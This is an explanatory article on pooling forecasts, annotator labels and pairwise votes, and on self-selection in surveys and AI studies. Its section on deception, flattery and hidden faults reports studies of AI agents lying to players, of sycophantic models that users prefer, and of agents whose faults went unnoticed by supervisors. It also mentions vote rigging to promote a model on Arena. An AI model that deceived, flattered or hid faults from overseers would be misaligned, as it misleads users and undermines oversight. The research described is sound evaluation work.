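Some forecasters prefer weighting judges unequally to taking a median. *Metaculus and medians*, a forum post, quotes a critic who had good reason to think that the digital currency Tether would not collapse in 2021. A market would have let him bet heavily on that belief, but on Metaculus his forecast counted no more than a bluffer's guess. But a median also limits the influence of wildly overconfident people, including those who would bet a fortune.

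The Good Judgment Project's experiment is also the main test of a market against polls. The market beat the simple mean, which shows that unweighted pooling left useful information unused. Adjusted team polls later beat the market, so the market had missed some useful information as well. The polls' lead was largest early in long questions. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, asked traders to state a probability as well as trade. Combining the stated probabilities with the prices gave significantly more accurate forecasts of geopolitical events than prices alone, so a market organiser may as well ask for both.

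Prediction markets are better suited to forecasting next year's AI benchmark results than distant milestones. A contract that pays $1 in 2040 is worth about 51 cents in 2026 to someone who could earn 5% a year elsewhere, even if the event is certain. Unless the exchange pays interest on the money it holds, a low price could reflect the wait as much as doubt about the event.

### Metaculus on AI questions

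The most detailed reviews of Metaculus's record on AI date from 2023 or earlier. As on other forecasting platforms, the forecasts come from the site's users rather than the general public, but few other open crowds have forecast AI for as long.

*Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* reports that the Community Prediction had an average Brier score of 0.210 on yes-or-no questions about AI, measured over the life of each question. Always predicting the rate at which earlier AI questions had resolved "yes" would have scored 0.248, about the same as answering 50% every time. Across all subjects, the Community Prediction scored 0.127 and the simple rule 0.247. The crowd therefore knew something about AI, but it improved on the rule by much less than it did across all subjects.

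*An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* found a similar Brier score of 0.2027 on an earlier set. If the forecasts had been perfectly calibrated, the expected score would have been 0.2032. Someone who always said 28% or 72%, and was right about how often such events happen, would score about 0.20. On that evidence, the forecasters were rightly unsure rather than overconfident.

Metaculus (2023) reviewed its own AI forecasts in response to a claim that they were close to chance. It concluded that they clearly beat simple baselines and that forecasters did better on questions about quantities and dates than on yes-or-no questions. Results from a separate AI tournament were less encouraging on that last point. According to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had resolved by June 2023. Open Philanthropy gives an average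 logarithmic score of 0.701 when the questions closed, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions of this type on Metaculus. Higher scores are better, and a forecast that treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely scores zero. About 30% of the tournament's AI forecasts scored zero or lower.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* also mentions an analysis of 64 AI questions from July 2021, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, both experts and superforecasters expected less progress than occurred. An organiser who had started correcting a panel's forecasts for optimism in 2021 would probably have made the next ones less accurate.

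The site also used to publish the Metaculus Prediction, which weighted and adjusted forecasters according to their records. On 46 AI questions, it scored 0.128 at the time of resolution, better than the Community Prediction's 0.198. This gap supports using weights on AI questions, but the averages seem to depend heavily on which questions they include. A year before resolution, the scores were 0.107 and 0.254, on only 13 questions. The Metaculus Prediction therefore looks more accurate a year ahead than at resolution, although forecasts should improve as the outcome approaches. Across all questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.107 and the Community Prediction 0.108. Metaculus retired the weighted version in November 2024.

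Metaculus still uses track records to pick its paid Pro Forecasters, who need at least 75 resolved questions and a year's experience across several subjects. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an article from July 2026, puts the Pros well ahead of the Community Prediction on the site's general questions. Few people could build a record that long on AI alone. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of attempts to predict advanced AI.

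An organiser can weight judges by their accuracy on other subjects, but skill may not transfer. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had earned that title mostly by forecasting geopolitics, and they underestimated AI progress by more than the domain experts did. For a lay panel with fewer than about 30 resolved AI questions, equal weights are safer, except that plainly careless judges should get less weight.

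## Pooling labels and pairwise votes on AI outputs

A company that wants to know how often its chatbot gives harmful replies can pay several people (annotators) to label each reply, then pool their labels. Most of these labels will never have an outcome to check them against, unlike forecasts, which can be scored once the outcome is known. The company therefore has to work out both the right labels and the annotators' skill from the labels it collected.

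### From majority vote to Dawid–Skene

Majority vote gives each reply its most common label. It requires no information about annotators' past accuracy, and it works well in a large group of independent annotators who are right more often than not. *Snorkel* (2017), a paper on producing training data quickly, quotes an upper limit on the error rate of majority vote. If n annotators label everything and their average accuracy, a, is above one half, the limit is e^(−2n(a − ½)²). Fifty annotators with an average accuracy of 70% would mislabel at most 1.8% of replies.

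Few organisers buy fifty labels per reply, and with only three annotators, one careless person matters a lot. Suppose A is right 95% of the time, B and C are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. Their majority vote is right only 82% of the time, so A's labels alone would be more accurate. But without an answer key, the organiser doesn't know that A is the most accurate annotator.

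Dawid and Skene proposed a way round this in 1979. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they wanted to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used the method to label video clips for boredom and engagement, sets it out in four steps:

1. Guess the label of each item from the annotators' answers, for instance by majority vote.
2. Work out each annotator's error rate, treating the guesses as correct.
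3. Work out the most likely label of each item again, taking those error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Suppose A, B and C label ten replies, about half of them harmful. All three agree on three replies. B disagrees with the other two on three replies, C on another three, and A on the remaining one. Measured against the majority label, A's error rate is 10%, and B's and C's are each 30%.

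On the reply where A disagreed with B and C, A said "harmful" and they said "harmless". If the reply is harmful, A was right and the other two were wrong, and the probability of these labels is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081. If it is harmless, the probability is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049. The probability that the reply is harmful is therefore 0.081 / (0.081 + 0.049), or 62%, so its label changes to "harmful". Against the revised labels, A has made no errors and B and C have made four each. Another round changes no labels, so the procedure stops.

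The method can identify A as accurate because accurate people agree with everyone more often than careless people agree with each other. A agreed with B and with C on six replies each, while B and C agreed on only four. In practice, ten replies are too few to trust. An error rate of zero would let A overrule any number of other people, so it's sensible to add a small allowance for mistakes A hasn't made yet.

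Unlike the example, the full method keeps each label as a probability, such as 62%, instead of settling it in every round. It also estimates how common each label is and gives each annotator a separate error rate for each true label. An annotator who flags 95% of harmful replies but also 50% of harmless ones is only 1.9 times as likely to say "harmful" when a reply is harmful as when it is harmless, so that label provides little information. Their "harmless" label is more informative, because they are ten times as likely to give it when the reply is harmless.

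*Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) shows that once the error rates are known, the method amounts to a weighted vote. With two labels and equal error rates on both, an annotator's weight is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their accuracy to their error rate. An annotator who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so eight of the weaker annotators would all have to agree to outvote the stronger one.

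### When most annotators make the same mistake

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that annotators' answers are independent of one another, given an item's true label. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls this the model's key assumption. If most annotators share a misconception, the model treats their agreement as a sign of accuracy.

Suppose three of five annotators assume that any medical reply with citations is correct, and the other two look the citations up. When the citations are fake, the careful pair lose the vote three to two. Dawid–Skene then counts those losses as their errors and gives their votes less weight. If it rates the three at 90% accuracy and the pair at 60%, it gives the wrong label a probability of 99.7%. A majority vote would also be wrong, but the organiser could see that it was close.

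In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested Dawid–Skene on nine language models, which share many more mistakes than people do. The models judged, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, and the answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. On one set of 1,000 questions, Dawid–Skene was right 70.7% of the time and majority vote 72.0%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, compared with an expected number below one if their errors had been independent. On three other sets, Dawid–Skene ranged from 0.1 points worse than majority vote to 0.8 points better, so it usually brought no gain but did no serious harm.

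Kohli estimated that the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes on the sentence questions, and that ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found that ten other model judges were worth about 3.5 independent votes. They also found that in up to 28% of comparisons between two AI systems, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

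The labels alone cannot reveal a mistake that nearly everyone makes. Hossain and colleagues recommend using trusted examples to choose the voting method before applying it to new data. For a lay panel, that means including some replies that specialists have already checked. If the panel's pooled label is wrong on one reply in ten, a random set of 30 checked replies has a 96% chance of including at least one such mistake.

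### Turning pairwise votes into ratings

Many judgements of AI output have no right label, and people may use a scale from 1 to 10 very differently. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the platform now called Arena, uses pairwise votes because it is hard to get a large and varied group of users to apply the same grading standard. Voters only have to say which of two replies is better.

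The Bradley–Terry model turns these votes into one rating per AI model. On the 400-point scale, the chance that a voter prefers model A to model B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings.

| A's lead in points | Chance that a voter prefers A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

A computer finds the ratings that make the actual votes most likely. If there are only two models, A and B, and A wins 64 of 100 votes, A's rating is 100 points higher than B's. Only the gaps between ratings matter, since adding 500 points to every rating would not change the predicted win percentages.

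The model assumes that preferences line up on a single scale, so if A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A should beat C 76% of the time. Voters don't have to be that consistent, and when they aren't, a rating only summarizes how an AI model did against a particular mix of opponents. Arena shows some pairs more often than others, so Chiang and colleagues gave extra weight to votes on rarely shown pairs to make every pair count equally.

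A vote between two models can also change a third model's position. Suppose A and B have split 100 votes evenly, and C has won 64 of 100 votes against B but has never been compared with A. C is then 100 points ahead of both. If 20 more people compare A with B and all prefer A, A moves 58 points ahead of B, and C's lead over A shrinks to about 42 points, although nobody has cast a new vote on C. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out that someone can use this effect to promote a model by rigging votes between other models.

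### Margins of error and ties

A rating's confidence interval shows how much the rating could vary depending on which votes happened to come in. For a model that wins about half its votes against opponents with known ratings, the 95% margin is roughly 681/√n points, where n is the number of votes. Arena's November margins for Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon closely match this formula. Each model would need about 58,000 votes before Carbon's four-point lead exceeded the margin of error for the difference between them.

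Chiang and colleagues account for these margins in their ranking. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval is above its own, so models with overlapping intervals can share first place. They also widen the intervals so that all of them are likely to contain their true values at once. Otherwise, about five of every 100 intervals would miss the true value.

A model that leads by less than the margin of error can lose first place when very few votes are removed. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues found and removed the votes that most influenced Arena's ranking. Dropping 0.003% of the votes, or about two in every 60,000, changed which model came first. This is a worst case, since removing the same number at random would hardly ever matter, and it mostly shows that the top models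 were nearly tied. Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller test with expert annotators and carefully written questions, were harder to change this way.

The organiser also has to decide how to treat ties. Huang and colleagues explain that Arena counts a tie as one win and one loss for each model, and a clear result as two wins for one model and two losses for the other. If A wins 45 of 100 votes, B wins 25 and 30 are ties, A comes out 70 points ahead. Arena's designers also suggested leaving out ties, which would put A 102 points ahead. The order stays the same in a simple case like this, but a published gap is hard to interpret unless the organiser says how it treats ties.

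Ratings can't show whether either reply was any good. Arena lets voters choose "both are bad", but their standards change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the period, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose among people who kept voting as well as among newcomers. In 2024 the stronger model's share of clear wins showed no trend.

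The voters had become harder to please without changing their minds about which model was better. An organiser who compares the share of "acceptable" replies in January and December could mistake rising standards for a worse product. Chen and colleagues largely removed the drift by measuring it on other unchanged models in the same months, which cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A company could correct for drift in a similar way by including a few old replies in every batch.

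### How often voters agree with experts

Arena's developers, Chiang and colleagues, published a check of its votes in 2024, on models that are now long out of date. They took random samples of 160 votes and asked experts to judge the same replies without seeing the models' names. The experts were graduate students at Berkeley, who spent three to five minutes on each pair and checked facts with a search engine. The experts agreed with the voters 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues called this good agreement and attributed the gap mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

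Those percentages are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4 Turbo was one of the two models in every pair and almost everybody preferred it. The last column of the table shows the agreement expected if two judges had picked GPT-4 Turbo as often as they did but otherwise at random. It assumes no ties.

| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Judges | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% |
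| Llama 2 13B | Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | The two experts | 89.8% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Voters and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Voters and expert 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | The two experts | 79.4% | 75.6% |

By this measure, a single vote is weak evidence of what an expert would think of the same two replies. The pooled votes did better, since voters and experts all ranked GPT-4 Turbo first. The voters chose it over Llama 2 13B 81% of the time, a lead of about 250 points. The first expert chose it 89% of the time, a lead of about 370 points. Random mistakes shrink the gaps between models without changing their order, but mistakes that favour one model, for example because voters like its formatting, can also change the order.

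Surge AI reached a much harsher verdict, disagreeing with 52% of the 500 Arena votes it reviewed. In one of its examples, the winning reply claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch one, though the rectangular pan has nearly twice the area. But Surge sells expert annotation, so it gains if buyers distrust volunteers. It doesn't explain how it chose the votes, how many people reviewed them, what standard they used or how often they agreed.

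If every vote had a winner, 52% disagreement would be slightly worse than tossing a coin. That could happen if Surge picked suspicious-looking votes or counted ties as disagreements. Its sample may also have included more closely matched models than the 2024 check, and experts too would disagree more about those. The two examples show that voters sometimes reward false answers, but the 52% figure isn't a usable estimate of how often they do.

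Newer studies of paid crowdworkers also find low agreement. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 workers judged how well 900 AI replies supported the user's control over their own decisions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, a typical worker scored 0.32 against the average of the others. OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.58 against the workers' average. The researchers tended to side with o3 when they reviewed cases where it disagreed with the workers, but they had also written o3's instructions.

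*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared crowdworkers with communication specialists. Both groups rated 200 conversations in which one person tried to comfort another, so the replies came from people rather than AI systems. The median agreement was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the experts and a language model, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. The crowd gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of 21 questions. Averaging several crowdworkers' ratings didn't close the gap, as one would expect when most of them are too generous.

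Two studies of other text tasks suggest caution in recruiting annotators. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models were closer than crowdworkers to human coders on material from 11 of 14 research papers. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5% of the time about whom "they" referred to, compared with 69.0% for other crowdworkers and 80.8% for local students with a background in English. A short test is a safer way to find skilled annotators than asking people whether they are experts.

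### Deception, flattery and hidden faults

A preference vote doesn't record whether a model lied or broke a rule. In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) tested whether lay people at an Italian science festival could detect deception by AI agents. Each player could ask two agents up to four questions each about a fictional crime, knowing that exactly one agent was allowed to lie. The player then chose which one to shut off.

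Players picked the deceptive agent in 235 of 415 games, or 56.6%, which is only a little better than guessing. Extra questions didn't clearly help, and players who accused an agent directly did worse. Yet the deceptive agent hedged more and replied with a question of its own three times as often. A simple statistical classifier based on such signs was right 75.6% of the time. But the classifier had learned from games with known answers, while the players had no training, so the gap may be due more to practice than to human ability.

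The researchers scored players individually and did not pool their verdicts. If 101 people judged the same evidence independently, each with a 56.6% chance of being right, their majority would be right 91% of the time. But in the hardest of the three stories, where the liar also pretended to be someone else, players were right only 46.7% of the time. At that rate, the majority would be right about 25% of the time. The differences between the stories could be due to chance, so either figure would need a larger test before anyone used it to design a panel.

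Even the answer key can be disputed. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that when researchers put a model in a story that encourages lying, it is unclear whether the model is trying to deceive anyone or just playing a part. In the festival game, the deceptive agent was also free to tell the truth, so some players may have had few lies to find.

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is especially hard to measure by votes because the voter is the person being flattered. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes research in which people preferred and trusted the more sycophantic models. It also cites studies in which users took fluent writing or citations as evidence of accuracy. A high share of thumbs-up votes therefore can't show that a chatbot is honest. It would make more sense to ask people outside the conversation whether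 the reply just repeats the user's opinion, and to include some cases where the user is plainly wrong.

Pooling also fails if nobody makes the check that matters. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents whose work contained faults that caused no visible error. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed such a fault. A majority vote among them would have approved the work. Lay reviewers may have less technical skill than these participants, so an organiser who wants them to catch rule-breaking should tell them what to check and show them the relevant records.

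### When disagreement isn't error

Majority vote and Dawid–Skene both assume that each item has one right label. That's reasonable for a date or a sum, but whether a joke about religion is harmful may depend on the annotator's values. Suppose 100 people label such a joke and 60 call it harmless. The majority label is "harmless", the same as if 98 had said so. A panel of five people drawn at random from a population split 60–40 would choose "harmful" 32% of the time, so a published label may depend on which annotators were on the panel.

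The split may also follow group lines. Say 20 of the 100 annotators belong to the religion in question, and 18 of them call the joke harmful, compared with 22 of the other 80. The smaller group will lose the vote on every joke like this one. Dawid–Skene would also give their labels less weight, even though the jokes are about them, because it would estimate a high error rate from their regular disagreement with the majority.

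One alternative is to report the whole distribution, in this case 60% harmless and 40% harmful. This is possible for the sentence questions in Kohli's study, which came from a collection with 100 human labels per question. At least 80 people chose the same answer on only 179 of the 1,000 questions in one set. Kohli acknowledges that where people are badly split, the majority answer may be only the most popular one. The collection exists to study disagreement, so people may well agree more in everyday labelling. The drawback of reporting the distribution is that estimating a 60–40 split to within 10 points takes about 92 labels per item.

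The other option is to decide openly whose votes count and by how much. If every annotator counts equally, 40% call the joke harmful. If the two groups count equally regardless of size, the figure is 59% and the label changes. Neither weighting is more accurate. A company that wants to know how its users as a whole would react could use the first, and one that wants to avoid insulting a minority could report that minority's answers separately.

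An organiser should rule out simpler explanations before treating disagreement as a difference in values. Careless people disagree with their own earlier answers, so showing some items twice helps identify them. Vague questions also produce disagreement. The experts in Kumar and colleagues' study agreed well on whether someone had asked questions to explore the other person's feelings, but much less on whether a reply communicated understanding. If specialists can't apply a label consistently, its definition probably needs work before anyone analyses the annotators' backgrounds.

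Experts can also be the wrong people to ask. For nine of the questions in that study, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies. On six of the nine, the crowd's ratings agreed with the support seekers' ratings more than the experts' did (median agreement 0.33 versus 0.11). If a chatbot is meant to make people feel understood, that is a good reason to prefer lay ratings. However, Kumar and colleagues warn that politeness may have inflated both the crowd's and the support seekers' scores, which would make their opinions look more alike than they were.

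## Finding and correcting self-selection in surveys and forecasting crowds

Suppose a company with a million users wants to know what share of them like its chatbot. It puts a questionnaire on its website, and 10,000 users answer it honestly. The result could still be off by 25 percentage points, whereas a random sample of just 100 users would usually be within 10. The error comes from how the volunteers differ from the other users, and a short formula gives its size.

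### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error of a sample's average is always the product of three numbers:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between taking part and the answer across the whole population. It is positive if people with higher answers are more likely to respond. The middle number depends only on f, the share of the population that takes part. The last number, σ, is the standard deviation of everyone's answers, including those that nonparticipants would have given. The formula holds however people came to take part, as long as they answer truthfully.

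For the company, f is 0.01, so the middle number is √99, or 9.95. On a yes-or-no question that splits users evenly, σ is 0.5. If ρ is 0.05, the error is

0.05 × 9.95 × 0.5 = 0.249

or about 25 points. A random sample of n people has a typical error of σ/√n, which comes to 25 points when n is four. By this standard, the 10,000 volunteers are worth about four people picked at random.

A correlation (ρ) of 0.05 between liking the chatbot and answering the survey is not negligible when so few people respond. If half of all users like the chatbot and the survey puts the share at 75%, then 7,500 of the 500,000 who like it responded, compared with 2,500 of the 500,000 who don't, so satisfied users were three times as likely to answer. Even if only satisfied users had answered, ρ would have been just 0.1. Random sampling from a million people typically keeps ρ near 0.001. It therefore makes sense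 to convert a correlation into response rates before calling it small.

Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump in a large survey about the 2016 American election. At that value, a survey of 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would underestimate his share by about 2.5 points and be no more accurate than a random sample of 400. Its conventional margin of error would be less than 0.1 points, which would make people far too confident in the wrong estimate.

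Recruiting more volunteers may not help. If the company doubled its volunteers to 20,000 but satisfied users were still three times as likely to answer, the survey would still show 75%, and ρ would rise from 0.05 to 0.07. If ρ instead stayed at 0.05, the error would drop to 17.5 points. Under Meng's "law of large populations", the error of a self-selected sample, relative to that of a random sample of the same size, grows with the square root of the population. This law also assumes a fixed ρ, which may be unrealistic when people's reasons for answering stay the same.

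Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because everyone in the sample took part. The calculation also requires the true answer, which became available for two very large American surveys about COVID-19 vaccination. One was run through Facebook, with about 250,000 responses a week, and the other by the Census Bureau, with about 75,000. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) compared them with official vaccination records. By May 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points, and the Census Bureau survey by 14.

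*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to this research, objects that surveys have sources of error besides who responds, and that no single number can show whether a survey suits every purpose. For example, if some people falsely claim to be vaccinated, a ρ calculated from the total error will be misleading. The reply adds that ρ doesn't show whether a survey tracks trends well. This is fair, since a survey that is always 15 points too high can still show how fast the true figure is rising.

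### An unrepresentative crowd that forecast well

In late 2024, the website AI Digest began inviting people, mainly through posts on X and its monthly newsletter, to forecast how AI would progress during 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped analyse the answers of the 421 people who took part. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience with AI, mostly five years or less, so the participants were junior specialists and interested outsiders rather than a lay panel. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

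Few people would call this a cross-section of any country, but several of its median forecasts were close.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts' baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
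| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Self-selection makes a crowd's forecasts worse only if whatever drew people in also pushes their forecasts away from the outcome. Here, self-selection seems to have had little effect on accuracy. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than others did, but Epoch AI found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Those who expected them later did slightly better, though the difference could be chance. The crowd's median forecasts were too high on SWE-bench Verified but too low on OSWorld and Cybench, whereas they would all have been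 too high if belief in rapid progress had distorted every forecast.

The forecasters could also all see recent benchmark scores, and a score one year ahead depends heavily on those. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% while the survey was open, and two-thirds of the people on its leaderboard answered after that. For them, 40% was a much less bold forecast than it looks in the table. Some of the accuracy may also be luck. The RE-Bench result comes from a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks that other recent models might have scored higher.

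The crowd did worse on questions about the wider world. Its revenue forecast was too low, partly because the survey gave an out-of-date starting value of $4.7 billion a year. The companies' combined revenue had reached an annual rate of about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure people saw. The same multiple of the correct figure would have been about $22 billion, still well short of the actual $30.4 billion. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the danger from its own models. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose, so the average Brier score was 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time.

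Self-selection would most obviously affect the question about public concern, where the median was more than three times too high. People who read a newsletter about AI progress probably know many others who worry about it. But *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that staff at AI Futures Project, which published it, did particularly well on this question, even though they work on the risks of rapid AI progress. Strong concern therefore doesn't always lead people to overestimate other people's concern. However, the comparison includes only three staff members, all of whom had agreed to let their names be published. If colleagues with poor scores kept their names private, self-selection distorts this comparison too.

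People who gave later dates for human-level machines predicted the benchmarks at least as well as others did. The accurate benchmark forecasts therefore give little support to the reading, which AI Futures Project calls naive, that such machines are on track for 2030. The 2030 median describes the 421 people who answered, and Epoch AI says that views like theirs are fairly common among people who work on AI safety. A new edition of the survey closed on 25 January 2026. It covers benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion for all of 2026, so a full comparison will not be possible until the year ends.

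### LEAP's public group

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey, reports what "the public" expects from AI. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the researchers formed this group by inviting about 2,600 people who had been highly engaged in the Institute's earlier projects on CloudResearch Connect, a site where people take part in studies for pay, rather than by drawing a random sample. Those projects had required serious effort over several weeks. Few of the first respondents were Republicans over 50 or people with no more than a high-school education, so the researchers recruited more of both. They then weighted the answers so that the group matched the US population by age, gender, ethnicity, income, education and party.

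After this weighting, the group has about the right share of older Republicans, but they are older Republicans who were willing to spend weeks on forecasting research. They may follow the news more closely than other older Republicans or be more comfortable with computers. No census counts how many Americans have these traits, so the researchers have no population figure to weight the group to.

The weights barely changed the results. In each of the first three rounds, the typical change in a public median was at most 0.01 standard deviations of the individual forecasts, and the largest was 0.2. This could mean the original sample was already close to the population on everything that matters to the forecasts. It could also mean that age, income and the other weighting variables have little to do with people's forecasts about AI, in which case weighting by them could not reveal or correct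 a selection problem.

The group's more and less accurate forecasters expected similar progress, which is mildly reassuring because keen volunteers might differ from everyone else in accuracy. But all of these forecasters are keen volunteers, so comparing them can't show what people who never join such studies would say.

The Institute knows more about selection among its experts because it had a list of the people it invited. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement in which many people worry about risks from AI, made up about 14% of the experts invited but 28% of those who responded, so they were about 2.4 times as likely to respond as other experts. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents, so they were about 0.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else. These ratios are rough because some respondents joined through later invitations.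 When the researchers reduced the Effective Altruism group's weight to match its share of invitees, the overall results hardly changed. This test is more useful than weighting by age because ties to Effective Altruism could plausibly affect both the decision to respond and the forecast.

### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

Self-selection can also distort experiments that assign people or tasks at random. Between February and June 2025, the AI evaluation organisation METR tested how AI tools affect experienced programmers' speed. The programmers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer when programmers could use AI.

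A larger version of the study began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first study, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Both results were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR (2026) believes the tools had become more helpful than these figures indicate, because the people and tasks that would have shown the largest benefits were missing.

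More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would cut the time by 10% on eight of them and by 80% on the other two, for an average saving of 24%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the experiment will measure a saving of 10%, however carefully METR assigns them.

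Some developers also failed to finish tasks after learning they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This can undo the benefit of random assignment, because the completed tasks in the two groups may no longer be similar. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. METR thinks the main cause was that developers now expected more from AI, but the two changes happened together. It calls its estimate a likely lower bound on AI's true benefit and says selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks.

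The possible remedies have drawbacks. METR could assign each developer to use AI on every task or on none, so that nobody could choose which tasks to risk having to do without AI. But the people most attached to AI would be even more likely to refuse to take part. METR could also give everyone the same tasks, though these would be less like the developers' ordinary work. Higher pay and shorter, more intensive sessions would probably persuade more people to accept the rules.

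A questionnaire doesn't require anyone to give up AI, but it relies on people's impressions. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work. Respondents said AI multiplied that value by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they remembered the organisation's earlier finding that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up. The average from such a survey depends on how many respondents know about that finding, and their ages and job titles wouldn't show who does.

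### How to look for self-selection

The most direct check is to put the same question to a small probability sample. A random sample of 400 people, nearly all of whom respond, has a margin of error of about 5 points. If 55% of them approve of a chatbot and 74% of the volunteers do, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The organiser should then rely on the small sample instead of merging the two. Meng argues that small, high-quality sources should get far more weight than their size suggests. In the opening example, the 10,000 volunteers are only as informative as four random respondents, so they would get about 1% of the weight when combined with a random sample of 400. Their written comments could still be very useful for finding faults.

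If a separate sample is too expensive, the organiser can include a question whose answer is known for the whole population. For example, a company could ask volunteers how often they used its chatbot last month and compare their answers with its records for all users. A large gap would suggest that the volunteers are unrepresentative, but a small gap would be less conclusive because volunteers could use the chatbot as much as everyone else and still like it more or less.

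Organisers who send reminders can compare early responders with late ones, on the assumption that people who answer only after several reminders are more like those who never answer. Suppose a company invites 1,000 people. The first message brings 300 replies, 70% of them favourable. A reminder brings 200 more, 60% favourable, and a second brings 100, 50% favourable. Of the 600 replies, 63% are favourable. If the trend continues and only 40% of the 400 people who didn't reply are favourable, the figure for all 1,000 is 54%.

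That last step is a guess, since people who never respond may differ from those who do. The comparison is also misleading if events between the first and last replies change people's answers. In AI Digest's survey, only the late forecasters had seen o3's results, so a difference between them and the early forecasters could reflect the news instead of the type of person.

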